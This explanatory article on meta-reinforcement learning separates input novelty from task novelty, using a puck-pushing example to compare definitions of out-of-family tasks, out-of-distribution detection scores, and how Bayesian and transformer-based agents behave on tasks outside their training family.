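# Novelty relative to a family of training tasks, and how it differs from novelty in the inputs

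## What is the difference between a new input and a new task?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by letting it act and rewarding the actions that turn out well. Developers often train an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. After training, the agent can meet two kinds of novelty. *Input novelty* means that its observations look unlike anything in training. *Task novelty* means that the hidden rules behind the observations (the dynamics or the goal) differ from those of every training task. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone, as a toy example shows.

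A puck sits on a straight track. The agent pushes it with force a, and the puck moves a distance

y = θa + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The number θ expresses how freely the puck slides, and the agent cannot observe it. In training the agent pushed many pucks, each with its own θ somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Now somebody paints one of these pucks green. The camera image is new, but the puck slides as it did before, and everything the agent learned about pushing still holds. Then somebody swaps in a puck with the old paint and a slicker underside, so that θ = 2. The image is familiar, yet a push of force 1 sends the puck 2 units on average, and no training puck averaged more than 1.5.

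| | θ between 0.5 and 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original paint** | Familiar input, familiar task | Familiar input, new task: the puck overshoots |
| **Green paint** | New input, familiar task: only the image differs | New input, new task |

Engineers want novelty alarms so that a system can hand over control when it meets an unfamiliar situation. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes this use in self-driving cars. An alarm based on appearance would stop the agent for the green puck, which it can handle, but not for the slick one, which it has never learned to control.

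The distance travelled doesn't identify the slick puck by itself either, because a push of force 2 on an ordinary puck with θ = 1 also moves it 2 units on average. The combination of a small force and a long slide is unusual, but with this much noise it still occurs occasionally in the training family.

### Tasks and training families

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* maps each state to probabilities over actions, and an *episode* is one run from a starting state to a time limit. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. For the puck, the state is its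 position, the action is the force, the equation above gives the transition rule, and the reward might be closeness to a mark on the track. A *task* is one MDP with its dynamics and goal held fixed, so changing θ or moving the mark creates a different task.

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced a compact description of a whole set of such tasks. Its examples were bats of different weights, cups with different amounts of liquid, and cars that handle differently. In a hidden-parameter MDP, all tasks share the same states, actions and reward function, but the transition rule becomes P(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ is a short list of numbers that the agent cannot observe. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris assumed that a bounded number of such parameters fully determines the dynamics, that θ is drawn from a fixed prior distribution at the start of each task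 and stays constant until the next one, and that the agent knows when a new task has begun. These assumptions are strong, but they make the problem tractable because every observation within a task adds evidence about the same unknown θ.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their model on the cart-pole task, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the hidden parameters are the pole's mass and length. They fitted the model on data from seven settings, then gave it 50 data points from a new pole and used it to predict further motion. Its mean squared error was 0.00026, against 0.0084 for a model that had only the 50 points. Much of that gain came from having more data, because a model that treated all the poles as the same reached 0.00027. The hidden parameters helped mainly in predicting changes in velocity, where they cut the error by a factor of about three for the cart and six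 for the pole. Every test pole lay within the range of masses and lengths that the training poles spanned, so the experiment didn't test adaptation outside the family.

Later papers relax these assumptions. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) uses a generalised version in which the hidden parameters affect rewards as well as dynamics. That extension is needed here because a goal can be new, just as a friction coefficient can. The paper's motivating example is similar to the slick puck. A ground robot with no terrain sensor issues the same command from what appears to be the same state, but moves quite differently depending on the ground. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lets the hidden context change from step to step, as wind does, instead of keeping θ constant. For the puck, a constant θ within each episode is enough.

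The *training family* is the set of tasks that training could have drawn. For the puck, it is the whole interval from 0.5 to 1.5, including values such as 1.237 that no training puck had, so a task can be unseen without being novel. A task is *out-of-family* when no member of the family reproduces its behaviour, a condition with several formal grades. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 paper, uses a simpler criterion, that the task has zero probability in training and positive probability at test. Taken literally, this fails for a continuous θ because every single value has probability zero, so it is safer to ask whether θ lies in the range that training covered.

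*Meta-reinforcement learning* (meta-RL) trains an agent across such a family so that it adapts quickly. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the agent's behaviour to one task, using its history in that task. The outer loop samples many tasks, measures how well the inner loop adapted to each, and improves the inner loop. The survey's example is a robot cook that trains in many kitchens so that it can find its way around the next one, instead of learning to cook from scratch in every house.

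Beck and colleagues point out that such an agent needs to keep only one thing from its history, its *posterior over tasks*, which is the probability of each θ given the data so far. Suppose the agent starts with equal belief in every θ from 0.5 to 1.5, pushes with force 1, and the puck moves 2 units. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−(2 − θ)²/0.5) on that interval, which makes θ = 1.5 about 55 times as probable as θ = 0.5. The value θ = 2 fits the push best, but its posterior density is zero because its prior density was zero.

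Beck and colleagues note that test tasks can fall outside the support of the training distribution. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, for example, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) test a simulated four-legged "ant" on goal positions that its training tasks excluded. They want the ant to perform well on those goals. Detecting that a goal lies outside the training family is a separate problem, and the standard tools for it come from research on classifiers.

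### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used a simple score, the probability a classifier assigns to its top prediction, and treated low values as suspicious. This probability is misleading on its own, since a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, so ranking inputs by score still helped to tell digits from noise.

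Any threshold trades off false alarms against missed novel cases. The *false alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that trigger the alarm, and the *detection rate* is the share of novel cases that do. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score reached an AUROC of 0.90 at distinguishing digits from random noise.

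We can compute the same figures for the puck. Suppose the agent pushes each puck once with force 1, and the score is the distance travelled. Normal pucks have θ spread evenly over the training interval, and novel ones have θ = 2. Although the AUROC is about 0.90, a threshold at a distance of 2 catches only half of the novel pucks, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Catching 95% of them requires lowering the threshold to about 1.18, which raises the false alarm rate to 38%. Benchmarks often report this false alarm rate at 95% detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel also caution that AUROC is less informative when one class is much rarer than the other. If one puck in a hundred is novel, only about one alarm in nine is correct with the threshold at 2.

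A score based on paint would do worse on this test. Slick pucks in the original colour have the same distribution of images as normal pucks, so its AUROC is 0.5 no matter how good the camera is.

Because agents act over time, their detectors are also measured by *detection delay*, the number of steps between a change and the alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning detectors, computes it from the known onset of an injected fault, using thresholds set beforehand on fault-free runs. Suppose θ jumps to 2 partway through a series of pushes. With the threshold at a distance of 2, each push has an even chance of raising the alarm, so detection takes two pushes on average. False alarms also accumulate over time. A legitimate puck with θ = 1.5 exceeds the threshold on 16% of pushes, and over ten pushes the chance of at least one false alarm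 is 82%. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per step or per episode.

These figures relied on a constant force. Once the agent varies its pushes, distance alone stops working as a score, because force 2 on an ordinary puck looks like force 1 on a slick one. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore analyzes whole transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Unlike a classifier, an agent helps to produce its next observations through its actions, so a new task can also lead to new inputs. A puck that keeps overshooting will eventually reach a stretch of track where no training puck ever stopped. A detector that scores positions may then raise the alarm, but only after the agent has been pushing the unfamiliar puck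 for a while.

### The precedent in supervised learning

A similar distinction has long existed in supervised learning, where a model predicts a label y from an input x. The joint probability of inputs and labels splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), and Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, classify shifts in a data stream by which factor changes. If only P(x) changes, the result is *covariate shift*, also known as virtual drift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. If P(y | x) changes, the result is *real concept drift*, as when a reader's interests change but the supply of news articles stays the same. Both factors can also change together. For the puck, x is its appearance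 and the force, and y is the distance. Painting the puck green changes P(x), while making its underside slicker changes P(y | x).

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested detectors that cover only one factor, using streams of 20,000 samples with a change in the middle. A detector that compared only inputs found covariate shift within 1,000 samples but missed every pure concept change. Detectors that tracked the model's error rate raised alarms on pure covariate shift, even after Oda tuned them to avoid false alarms on unchanging data. Those alarms implied that the model should be retrained, which was the wrong remedy. Retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.002.

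Oda's monitor estimates the two changes separately and classified every drift correctly on these fairly simple streams. But it needs labels, and when they arrived 1,000 samples late, it detected real drift 1,000 samples later. A reinforcement-learning agent has less of this problem, at least for changes in dynamics, because the "label" of a transition is the next state, which the agent usually observes one step later without extra labeling.

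Several researchers have applied the distinction to reinforcement learning. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, pose the problem of detecting when a process's dynamics differ from those in training. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, separate "sensory" anomalies, which change what the agent observes but not the dynamics, from "semantic" anomalies, which change the transition rule, as a change in gravity would. These are the closest existing terms to input novelty and task novelty, but they don't match exactly, because a new goal with unchanged dynamics is a new task but not a semantic anomaly.

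The larger mismatch comes from the training family. An agent trained on many tasks meets a different P(y | x) every time the task changes. If a puck with θ = 0.8 is replaced by one with θ = 1.3, the stream has undergone real concept drift by Lu and colleagues' definition, and the environment contains a semantic anomaly by Nasvytis and colleagues' definition. But the change is routine for the agent, because training prepared it for such swaps. Only a puck whose response to pushing matches no θ between 0.5 and 1.5 is a new task, so a detector has to compare the data with the whole interval rather than a single "normal" transition rule.

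## What does it mean for a task to lie outside the training family?

Whether a puck matches some θ between 0.5 and 1.5 depends on a rule that turns each θ into a task. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) write this rule as a function g from a parameter space to the set of MDPs. In one of their examples, an agent moving in a plane must find a goal on a semicircle. There θ is an angle between 0 and π, and g(θ) is the MDP with its goal at that angle. For the puck, the rule is y = θa + noise.

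M_θ denotes the task with parameter θ, {M_θ} the whole collection, and p(θ) the distribution from which training draws θ. The training family contains every M_θ whose θ lies in the support of p, the range of values that training can draw. A task M belongs to the family if at least one M_θ in it has the same probabilities of next states and rewards as M for every state and action. Otherwise, M is out-of-family. This criterion compares only behaviour, so changing the puck's material matters only if it changes those probabilities.

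### Grades of novelty

| Case | Puck example | In the family? |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen member | θ = 1.237, a value that no training puck happened to have | Yes |
| Rare member | θ = 1.45, when 99% of training pucks had θ between 0.9 and 1.1 | Yes |
| Varied parameter beyond its range | θ = 2 | No |
| Constant factor that changes | The track, level throughout training, now slopes: y = θa + 0.5 + noise | No |
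| Structure that no θ reproduces | θ jumps to a new random value between 0.5 and 1.5 at every push | No |

Rarity is hard to define by probability density, because density depends on the units. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that an invertible relabelling of the data can change which points have low density. Suppose θ is uniform on its interval and an engineer records stickiness, 1/θ, instead. The density of stickiness is nine times as high for the slickest training pucks as for the stickiest. A detector with a density threshold could now treat sticky pucks as unusual, although each kind of puck turns up as often as before. Changing the units this way does not affect whether a task lies outside the support. In the new units the family runs from 0.67 to 2, and the slick puck with θ = 2 is still outside it, at 0.5.

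On the sloping track, a push of force 0 moves the puck by 0.5 on average, which no value of θ can produce. A designer who had thought of slopes could add a second parameter b, write y = θa + b + noise, and note that b was always 0 in training. Adding b doesn't account for the puck whose θ keeps jumping, because the spread of its slides grows with the force, and no constant θ and b produce that. But a single push of this puck has exactly the same distribution as a single push of a randomly chosen training puck, so it takes a series of pushes to tell them apart.

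With two or more parameters, a task can also be new because it combines familiar values that never appeared together in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which training varies friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. It calls setting both to 0.5 "combinatorial interpolation". The survey also describes this category as the convex hull of the training values, but its own example lies outside that hull. If training sloped the track only under pucks with θ = 1, the behavioural criterion classifies a puck with θ = 1.5 on a slope as out-of-family, because no puck in training moved that way.

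### Definitions that disagree

In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) define a task's novelty by which causal factors change. They start from a set H of such factors, which might include an object's mass or the health of a robot's actuator. A variable counts as a causal factor if changing it changes what the agent observes, and if some sequence of actions sorts the resulting observations into clusters more than a distance ε apart. Training varies a subset H′ of these factors and keeps the rest, H − H′, constant. A new task is *in-task-distribution* if every factor in H − H′ keeps its training value, and *out-of-task-distribution* if at least one changes. In their example, a robot learns to lift cubes of varying mass and size. A cube with an unseen combination of mass and size is in-task, but a broken actuator is out-of-task because the robot always trained with a healthy one.

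This definition sets no limit on the values of the factors in H′. A cube a thousand times heavier than any in training is still in-task, and so is a puck with θ = 2 or θ = 200. Sontakke and colleagues want the agent to generalise along factors it has practised and to flag unfamiliar causes. Expecting it to generalise to extreme values is optimistic. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that there is no reason to expect a standard policy to respond correctly to values it has never encountered.

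Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They call a task "out-of-support" if its parameters lie beyond the range covered by the training tasks, so θ = 2 is the standard case. In the agents they study, an encoder network compresses recent transitions into a code for the task, and the policy acts on that code. A parameter beyond the training range yields a code on which the policy never trained. They leave qualitatively different task families out of scope, and those are roughly the tasks that concern Sontakke and colleagues, so the two similar-sounding terms cover nearly complementary sets of tasks.

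Nasvytis and colleagues classify anomalies as sensory or semantic according to where a disturbance acts. One event can cause both, as in their example of a hailstorm that obscures a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery. They judge both kinds against a single normal environment.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, define novelty for single transitions. A transition is OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. They separate *environment-based* cases, where the transition rule has changed, from *state-based* cases, where the agent enters a state that it rarely met in training or whose outcomes are highly random. With T_t for the transition rule experienced in training, T_d for the one in deployment, Π for the policy and δ for a tolerance, their first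 condition is

P( T_t(s₂ | s₁, Π(s₁)) ≠ T_d(s₂ | s₁, Π(s₁)) ) > δ.

They then replace it with a condition on whether s₂ differs from its expected value under T_t, because they also want to flag transitions that were unpredictable even in training. An ordinary puck on a familiar but bumpy stretch of track could therefore count as OOD.

Prashant and colleagues trained with a single value for each physical parameter, and their definition doesn't carry over easily to a family. Suppose T_t pools the slides of all training pucks. At force 1, the pooled slides have a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.5 for any single puck. Read literally, the first condition then distinguishes every training puck from the training data. Yet the puck whose θ jumps at every push, which is out-of-family, matches the pooled rule exactly.

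The table below applies these definitions to the same cases. For Nasvytis and colleagues and Prashant and colleagues, θ = 1 serves as the one normal environment.

| Case | Sontakke and colleagues | Nasvytis and colleagues | Prashant and colleagues | Behavioural criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.8 | In-task | Semantic anomaly | OOD | In family |
| θ = 2 | In-task | Semantic anomaly | OOD | Out-of-family |
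| Sloping track | Out-of-task | Semantic anomaly | OOD | Out-of-family |
| θ = 1, but a worn arm delivers 80% of the force | Out-of-task | Semantic anomaly | OOD | In family |
| Green paint, θ = 1 | Out-of-task if colour counts as a factor | Sensory anomaly | OOD only if the state includes colour | In family |
| Hidden mark where no training task had one | Not a causal factor | No anomaly | Not OOD: they assume a fixed reward | Out-of-family |

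The worn arm shows why it matters whether tasks are compared by their causes or by their behaviour. A puck with θ = 1 under an arm that delivers 80% of each commanded force moves by 0.8a plus noise, just as a puck with θ = 0.8 would under a healthy arm. Sontakke and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that a broken actuator could make a light cube seem heavy. A maintenance crew would want to know whether the arm is at fault. If some other action would reveal the difference, the two tasks also differ in behaviour. If no action would, the agent can control the puck with what it already knows, and no alarm based on its transitions could identify the fault.

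Some authors use "out-of-distribution" for a whole collection of tasks. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, studies any mismatch between the distributions of training and test tasks, including tests on a narrower set than training. Testing only on pucks with θ between 0.9 and 1.1 is such a mismatch, although all of these pucks are familiar. Liu bounds the loss of performance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. For this harmless test, the divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution is infinite, because training includes tasks that never occur in the test. Liu derives a separate bound for such cases. If half the test pucks instead come from the training distribution and half have θ near 2, the divergence is only 0.69. The size of the divergence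 therefore doesn't show whether any individual task is new.

### Who draws the boundary?

Someone still has to specify the family before applying the behavioural criterion, and they can misplace its boundary if they look only at the recorded parameters and not at how those parameters combine to affect behaviour. Suppose the puck's θ is lubrication divided by mass, and training varied lubrication from 1 to 1.5 and mass from 1 to 2, so that θ runs from 0.5 to 1.5 as before. A new puck with lubrication 3 and mass 3 is outside both ranges, so someone checking the recorded parameters would call it novel. But its θ is 1, so it slides like a training puck with the same θ.

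Designers must also decide what counts as a parameter. In Procgen, a benchmark of generated video games, a random seed fixes each level, and agents usually train on 200 seeds. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats these seeds as the hidden context that identifies a task. It notes that the seed behind any other simulated randomness could be treated the same way, but leaves those seeds out because nobody controls such randomness in the real world. If the seed behind the puck's noise counted as part of θ, almost every episode would be a new task.

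A strict boundary is also more precise than anyone needs. A puck with θ = 1.51 is formally out-of-family, but with this much noise it takes 10,000 pushes of force 1 to shrink the standard error of its average slide to half the difference between its expected slide and that of the nearest puck in the family. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, build a tolerance into their definition. A state of the world is novel if its dissimilarity to every state the agent has experienced exceeds a threshold, and whoever states the theory must choose both the dissimilarity measure and the threshold. For the cart-pole task, they start two worlds from the same observed state, apply the same action, and square the difference between the next states. For the puck, this measure with a threshold of 0.01 puts the edge of the family at θ = 1.6 for pushes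 of force 1 and at about 1.53 for pushes of force 3, so the boundary depends on the actions the designer uses for the comparison.

The designer of a simulator knows p(θ), but often there is only a finite sample of training tasks, and the edge of the family is a guess. Suppose an engineer measures θ for 20 training pucks without knowing the true interval, and uses the smallest and largest values as its ends. The next puck from the same family falls outside them with probability 2/21, or nearly 10%. With ten independent parameters instead of one, 63% of tasks from the family fall outside the observed range of at least one parameter.

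Rimon and colleagues estimate p(θ) from such a sample by placing a smooth bump on each training task and averaging the bumps. For the smoothest densities they consider, their bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of training tasks and d is the number of parameters. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many tasks with one parameter and about 4,000 times as many with ten. They get a better bound when the tasks lie near a low-dimensional subspace, as the goals on the semicircle do.

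Even a good density estimate may be of little help in locating the family's edge. The bound assumes a density without jumps, but the puck's density drops from 1 to 0 at θ = 1.5. Gaussian bumps also give every θ a positive density, so the estimated family has no edge unless somebody cuts it off. Rimon and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds after such a cut, but making the cut requires knowing the parameter space in advance.

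An agent's uncertainty has the same source. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes how limited training leaves an agent with a posterior over the MDPs it might face in unseen contexts. Even an agent that sees the complete state doesn't know which MDP it is in, so the paper models this as a partially observable problem, the *epistemic POMDP*. Performance in that model equals expected performance at test time only if the prior is well specified. How far the family extends beyond the training sample therefore depends partly on an assumption that we can't check using the sample.

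### Is a new task just a new kind of input?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that task novelty is a separate phenomenon. An agent learns about its task only through its *trajectory* τ, the sequence of states, actions and any rewards it observes. Treat the whole trajectory as one long input, and a new task is simply a source of improbable inputs. For a policy π, the probability of a trajectory across the training family is

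p_π(τ) = ∫ p(θ) p_π(τ | θ) dθ,

which is the *prior predictive probability* of τ. Without rewards, the term inside the integral is

p_π(τ | θ) = ρ(s₀) ∏ π(a_t | h_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, θ),

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and h_t is the history up to step t.

The sceptic is right that an agent cannot tell two tasks apart if they give every trajectory the same probability under every policy. Whole trajectories also preserve relations that single observations lose. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, provide an example from supervised learning. They trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict y from x after seeing example pairs with y = w·x. Each task was a vector w of length 1 in ten dimensions, and training used only vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction.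 The inputs x followed the same Gaussian distribution in training and testing. Because w always has length 1, the values of y also have the same distribution for every task. A monitor that saw only x or only y could therefore do no better than guess whether a task was new, but the pairs carry that information. Models trained with a maximum angle below about 120° did well on new tasks within their training region and worse outside it, while models trained with larger maximum angles did well everywhere.

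But p_π(τ) depends on the policy as well as the task. Suppose the agent practised with forces up to 1 and now pushes an ordinary puck with force 3. The trajectory is improbable only because the agent has changed its behaviour. This problem has a partial remedy. The policy chooses actions from the history and has no access to θ, so its terms come out of the integral:

p_π(τ) = [∏ π(a_t | h_t)] × ∫ p(θ) ρ(s₀) ∏ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, θ) dθ.

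A detector can drop the bracket and score only how the environment responded to the actions. But no formula can recover information that the agent didn't collect. If the policy never pushes, a puck with θ = 2 stays as still as any other, apart from the noise. If the policy always pushes with force 1, a puck with θ = 0.8 on the sloping track behaves like one with θ = 1.3 on the level track. An out-of-family task differs from every member of the family under at least one possible policy, but the agent may not be following that policy.

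Treating the trajectory as one input also hides that it arrives one step at a time. After one push of force 1, a slide of 2 has a prior predictive density of 0.16, against 0.68 for a slide of 1, so it is hardly suspicious. After ten pushes, an average slide of 2 has a density of 0.0008, against about 1 for an average of 1. The puck whose θ jumps at every push is an extreme case, since its trajectories of length one are perfectly normal. A detector therefore needs a statistical test over the sequence that accumulates evidence and determines when there is enough.

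If the trajectory includes camera images, green paint also makes it improbable. A low value of p_π(τ) could then come from the harmless new colour or the dangerous new response to pushing. A detector has to score appearance and response separately to tell which, and this brings back the distinction the sceptic wanted to remove.

The reduction can fail completely when tasks differ in their goals. Suppose the designers computed rewards during training, but the agent doesn't observe them after deployment, and somebody moves the hidden mark beyond every position used in training. The puck slides as before, so the agent sees the same states and chooses the same pushes. Since p_π(τ) is identical before and after the move, any detector that uses only these trajectories has an AUROC of 0.5. Boult and colleagues call a change in the world "imperceptible" if it makes no difference to what the agent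 observes, and give the example of a second, invisible cart that never affects the first. The moved mark is also imperceptible in this sense, but unlike the invisible cart, it changes which pushes succeed.

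## What does a trained agent do when the task lies outside its family?

An agent that meets an unfamiliar task might be expected to become less certain about which task it is in. If the agent follows Bayes' rule exactly, the opposite can happen. After data D, its posterior density for θ is

p(θ | D) = p(θ) p(D | θ) / ∫ p(θ′) p(D | θ′) dθ′.

The posterior is therefore zero wherever the prior is zero, as it was for θ = 2 after a single push. Further data can only move probability around within the training family.

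### Surest when it is wrong

Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior on θ from 0.5 to 1.5 and pushes a puck 100 times with force 1. The noise gives the average slide ȳ a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the posterior density is proportional to exp(−200(ȳ − θ)²) on that interval. For an ordinary puck with θ = 1, ȳ is close to 1, and the posterior is a bell curve centered on ȳ with a standard deviation of 0.05.

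For the slick puck, ȳ is about 2, and only the far tail of the bell curve lies inside the interval. Let u be the distance below the upper end, so that θ = 1.5 − u. The exponent becomes

−200(0.5 + u)² = −50 − 200u − 200u².

The constant −50 cancels in Bayes' rule, and the last term hardly matters when u is small. The density therefore falls off roughly as exp(−200u), which has a standard deviation of 1/200 = 0.005. The agent is now 95% sure, wrongly, that θ lies between 1.485 and 1.5. This estimate is about ten times as precise as the one for the ordinary puck.

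| Pushes of force 1 | Posterior standard deviation, true θ = 1 | Posterior standard deviation, true θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The table assumes that the average slide equals its expected value. With n pushes, the standard deviation eventually shrinks as 1/√n for the ordinary puck and as 1/n for the slick one, so the contrast grows with more data.

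To reach a mark 3 units away, the agent pushes with force 2, because 2 × 1.5 = 3, but the puck slides 4 units. The overshoot counts as further evidence for the slickest puck in the family, so the posterior tightens around 1.5 and the agent makes the same push again.

An alarm that responds to a wide posterior would thus go off for ordinary pucks early in an episode and stay silent for the slick one. An alarm that responds to an unusually narrow posterior would catch the slick puck but miss the sloping track. Suppose a puck with θ = 0.8 is on the slope, and the agent makes 50 pushes with force 1 and 50 with force 2. The slides average 1.3 and 2.1 units, a combination that no puck on a level track produces. The best-fitting θ is 1.1, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.032. An ordinary puck with θ = 1.1 gives the same standard deviation under these pushes, because as long as the best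 fit is well inside the interval, the posterior's width depends on the forces and the noise level but not on the slide distances. Uncertainty about θ, whether high or low, is therefore not a signal of task novelty.

The constant that cancelled contained the useful information. An average slide of 2 is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times less probable under θ = 1.5 than under θ = 2. Bayes' rule compares members of the family only with one another, so a bad fit that they all share disappears from the posterior and can be detected only by testing the family as a whole.

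### How trained agents estimate the task

Most meta-RL agents only approximate this calculation. Kim and colleagues describe two influential designs from 2019, PEARL and VariBAD. PEARL's policy uses a code for the task to choose actions, as in the agents that Jeong and colleagues study, and its encoder network outputs a probability distribution over such codes. Training adjusts the encoder so that the agent estimates future reward accurately, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard normal. VariBAD learns to maintain a belief about its environment, which lets it weigh exploring against using what it already knows. Other agents have no separate estimate of the task. They use a network with memory and learn to identify the task implicitly by being trained to maximise reward over several episodes.

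These training objectives do little to determine what the encoder should output for a task that training could never produce. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* that encoder-based agents learn their whole adaptation procedure, so nothing guarantees that it will work on unfamiliar inputs. They instead adapt a model of the dynamics and rewards by gradient descent, the ordinary procedure for fitting a network to data, which can keep improving the model on any task. But the model's adapted code may be one that the policy never trained with, so their method also uses the improved model to generate artificial experience of the new task and continues training the policy on it.

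In the puck example, training leaves open how a network will estimate θ outside the training range. After 100 pushes of force 1, it could estimate θ by taking the average slide or by computing the exact posterior mean. On training pucks, the mean squared errors of these methods are 0.0025 and about 0.0023, so training only weakly favors the posterior mean. But when the average slide is 2, the first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.495. A network could learn either rule, or another that behaves differently beyond the training range. If it learns the simple average, it will control the slick puck well because it departs from exact Bayesian inference.

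### When networks generalise beyond their training tasks

Goddard and colleagues test this possibility with transformers that learn from examples in their input without any change to their weights, a process known as *in-context learning*. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one case of memory-based meta-learning, which also covers agents that adapt through a network's memory. The results from Goddard and colleagues are therefore relevant to meta-RL, although their transformers are given examples and don't have to collect them by acting.

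Each task is a vector w of length 1, and training uses only vectors within some angle φ of a fixed direction, a region called a spherical cap. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 models, one for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They then gave each model 50 examples of a new task and measured its error on task vectors at different angles from the centre of the cap.

Below the transition at about 120°, models with φ of at least 45° already had some success outside their cap. Above it, the error was low even for vectors nearly opposite the centre. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the labels moved the transition to about 135°. Both figures are approximate because φ was varied in 15° steps. The transition probably shifted because noisy examples make the training distribution more informative, so the network relies on it more.

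An exact Bayesian with the cap as its prior can't match this. Goddard and colleagues treat the vector in the cap closest to the true one as its best possible answer. For a 120° cap and a test vector 175° from the centre, the closest vector is 55° away, which gives a squared error of 2 − 2cos 55° ≈ 0.85. The posterior mean can get closer than that, because it is an average of vectors in the cap and so can lie inside the sphere. But for a vector directly opposite the centre, it still misses by at least half a unit, a squared error of 0.25. Transformers trained above the transition had much lower errors, which was possible only because they had failed to learn the Bayes-optimal solution for their training tasks. Which prior, if any, would reproduce their behaviour is an open question.

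Goddard and colleagues also compared the models with ordinary least squares, which fits w to the examples without any prior. Models trained on narrow caps beat least squares inside the cap when they had few examples. Models above the transition performed much like least squares everywhere. The assumptions that help an agent learn from few examples within its family can therefore also cause it to fail on tasks outside the family.

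The transition stayed at about 120° in both ten dimensions, where a cap of that angle covers 94% of the sphere, and three dimensions, where it covers only 75%, so high coverage alone doesn't explain the threshold. The angle was also about the same for models with two, three and ten layers. No general rule for the threshold has emerged, and it differed for other kinds of task. It was about 135° for a classification problem and about 60° or 135° for small nonlinear networks, depending on how the experimenters sampled the networks' weights.

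The number of training tasks matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues varied the number from 4 to 2,048 in a further 480 models. Models trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise reports that transformers move from memorising their training tasks to a more general solution as the tasks become more diverse, though its evidence for this comes from sequences within the training distribution.

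Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a partial theory. They analyse a simplified transformer whose training vectors lie in several low-dimensional subspaces, such as two different planes. They prove that the trained model can also handle vectors that combine these subspaces, including ones with zero probability in training, provided it has enough examples. The set of all such combinations is called the *span*. If the test vectors come from a q-dimensional subspace tilted out of the span by an angle θ (not the puck's θ), the error approaches

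q sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and more examples don't remove the first term. With q = 10 and a tilt of 30°, that term is 2.5. A small GPT-2 model, an early transformer language model that they trained from scratch on the same problem, behaved similarly.

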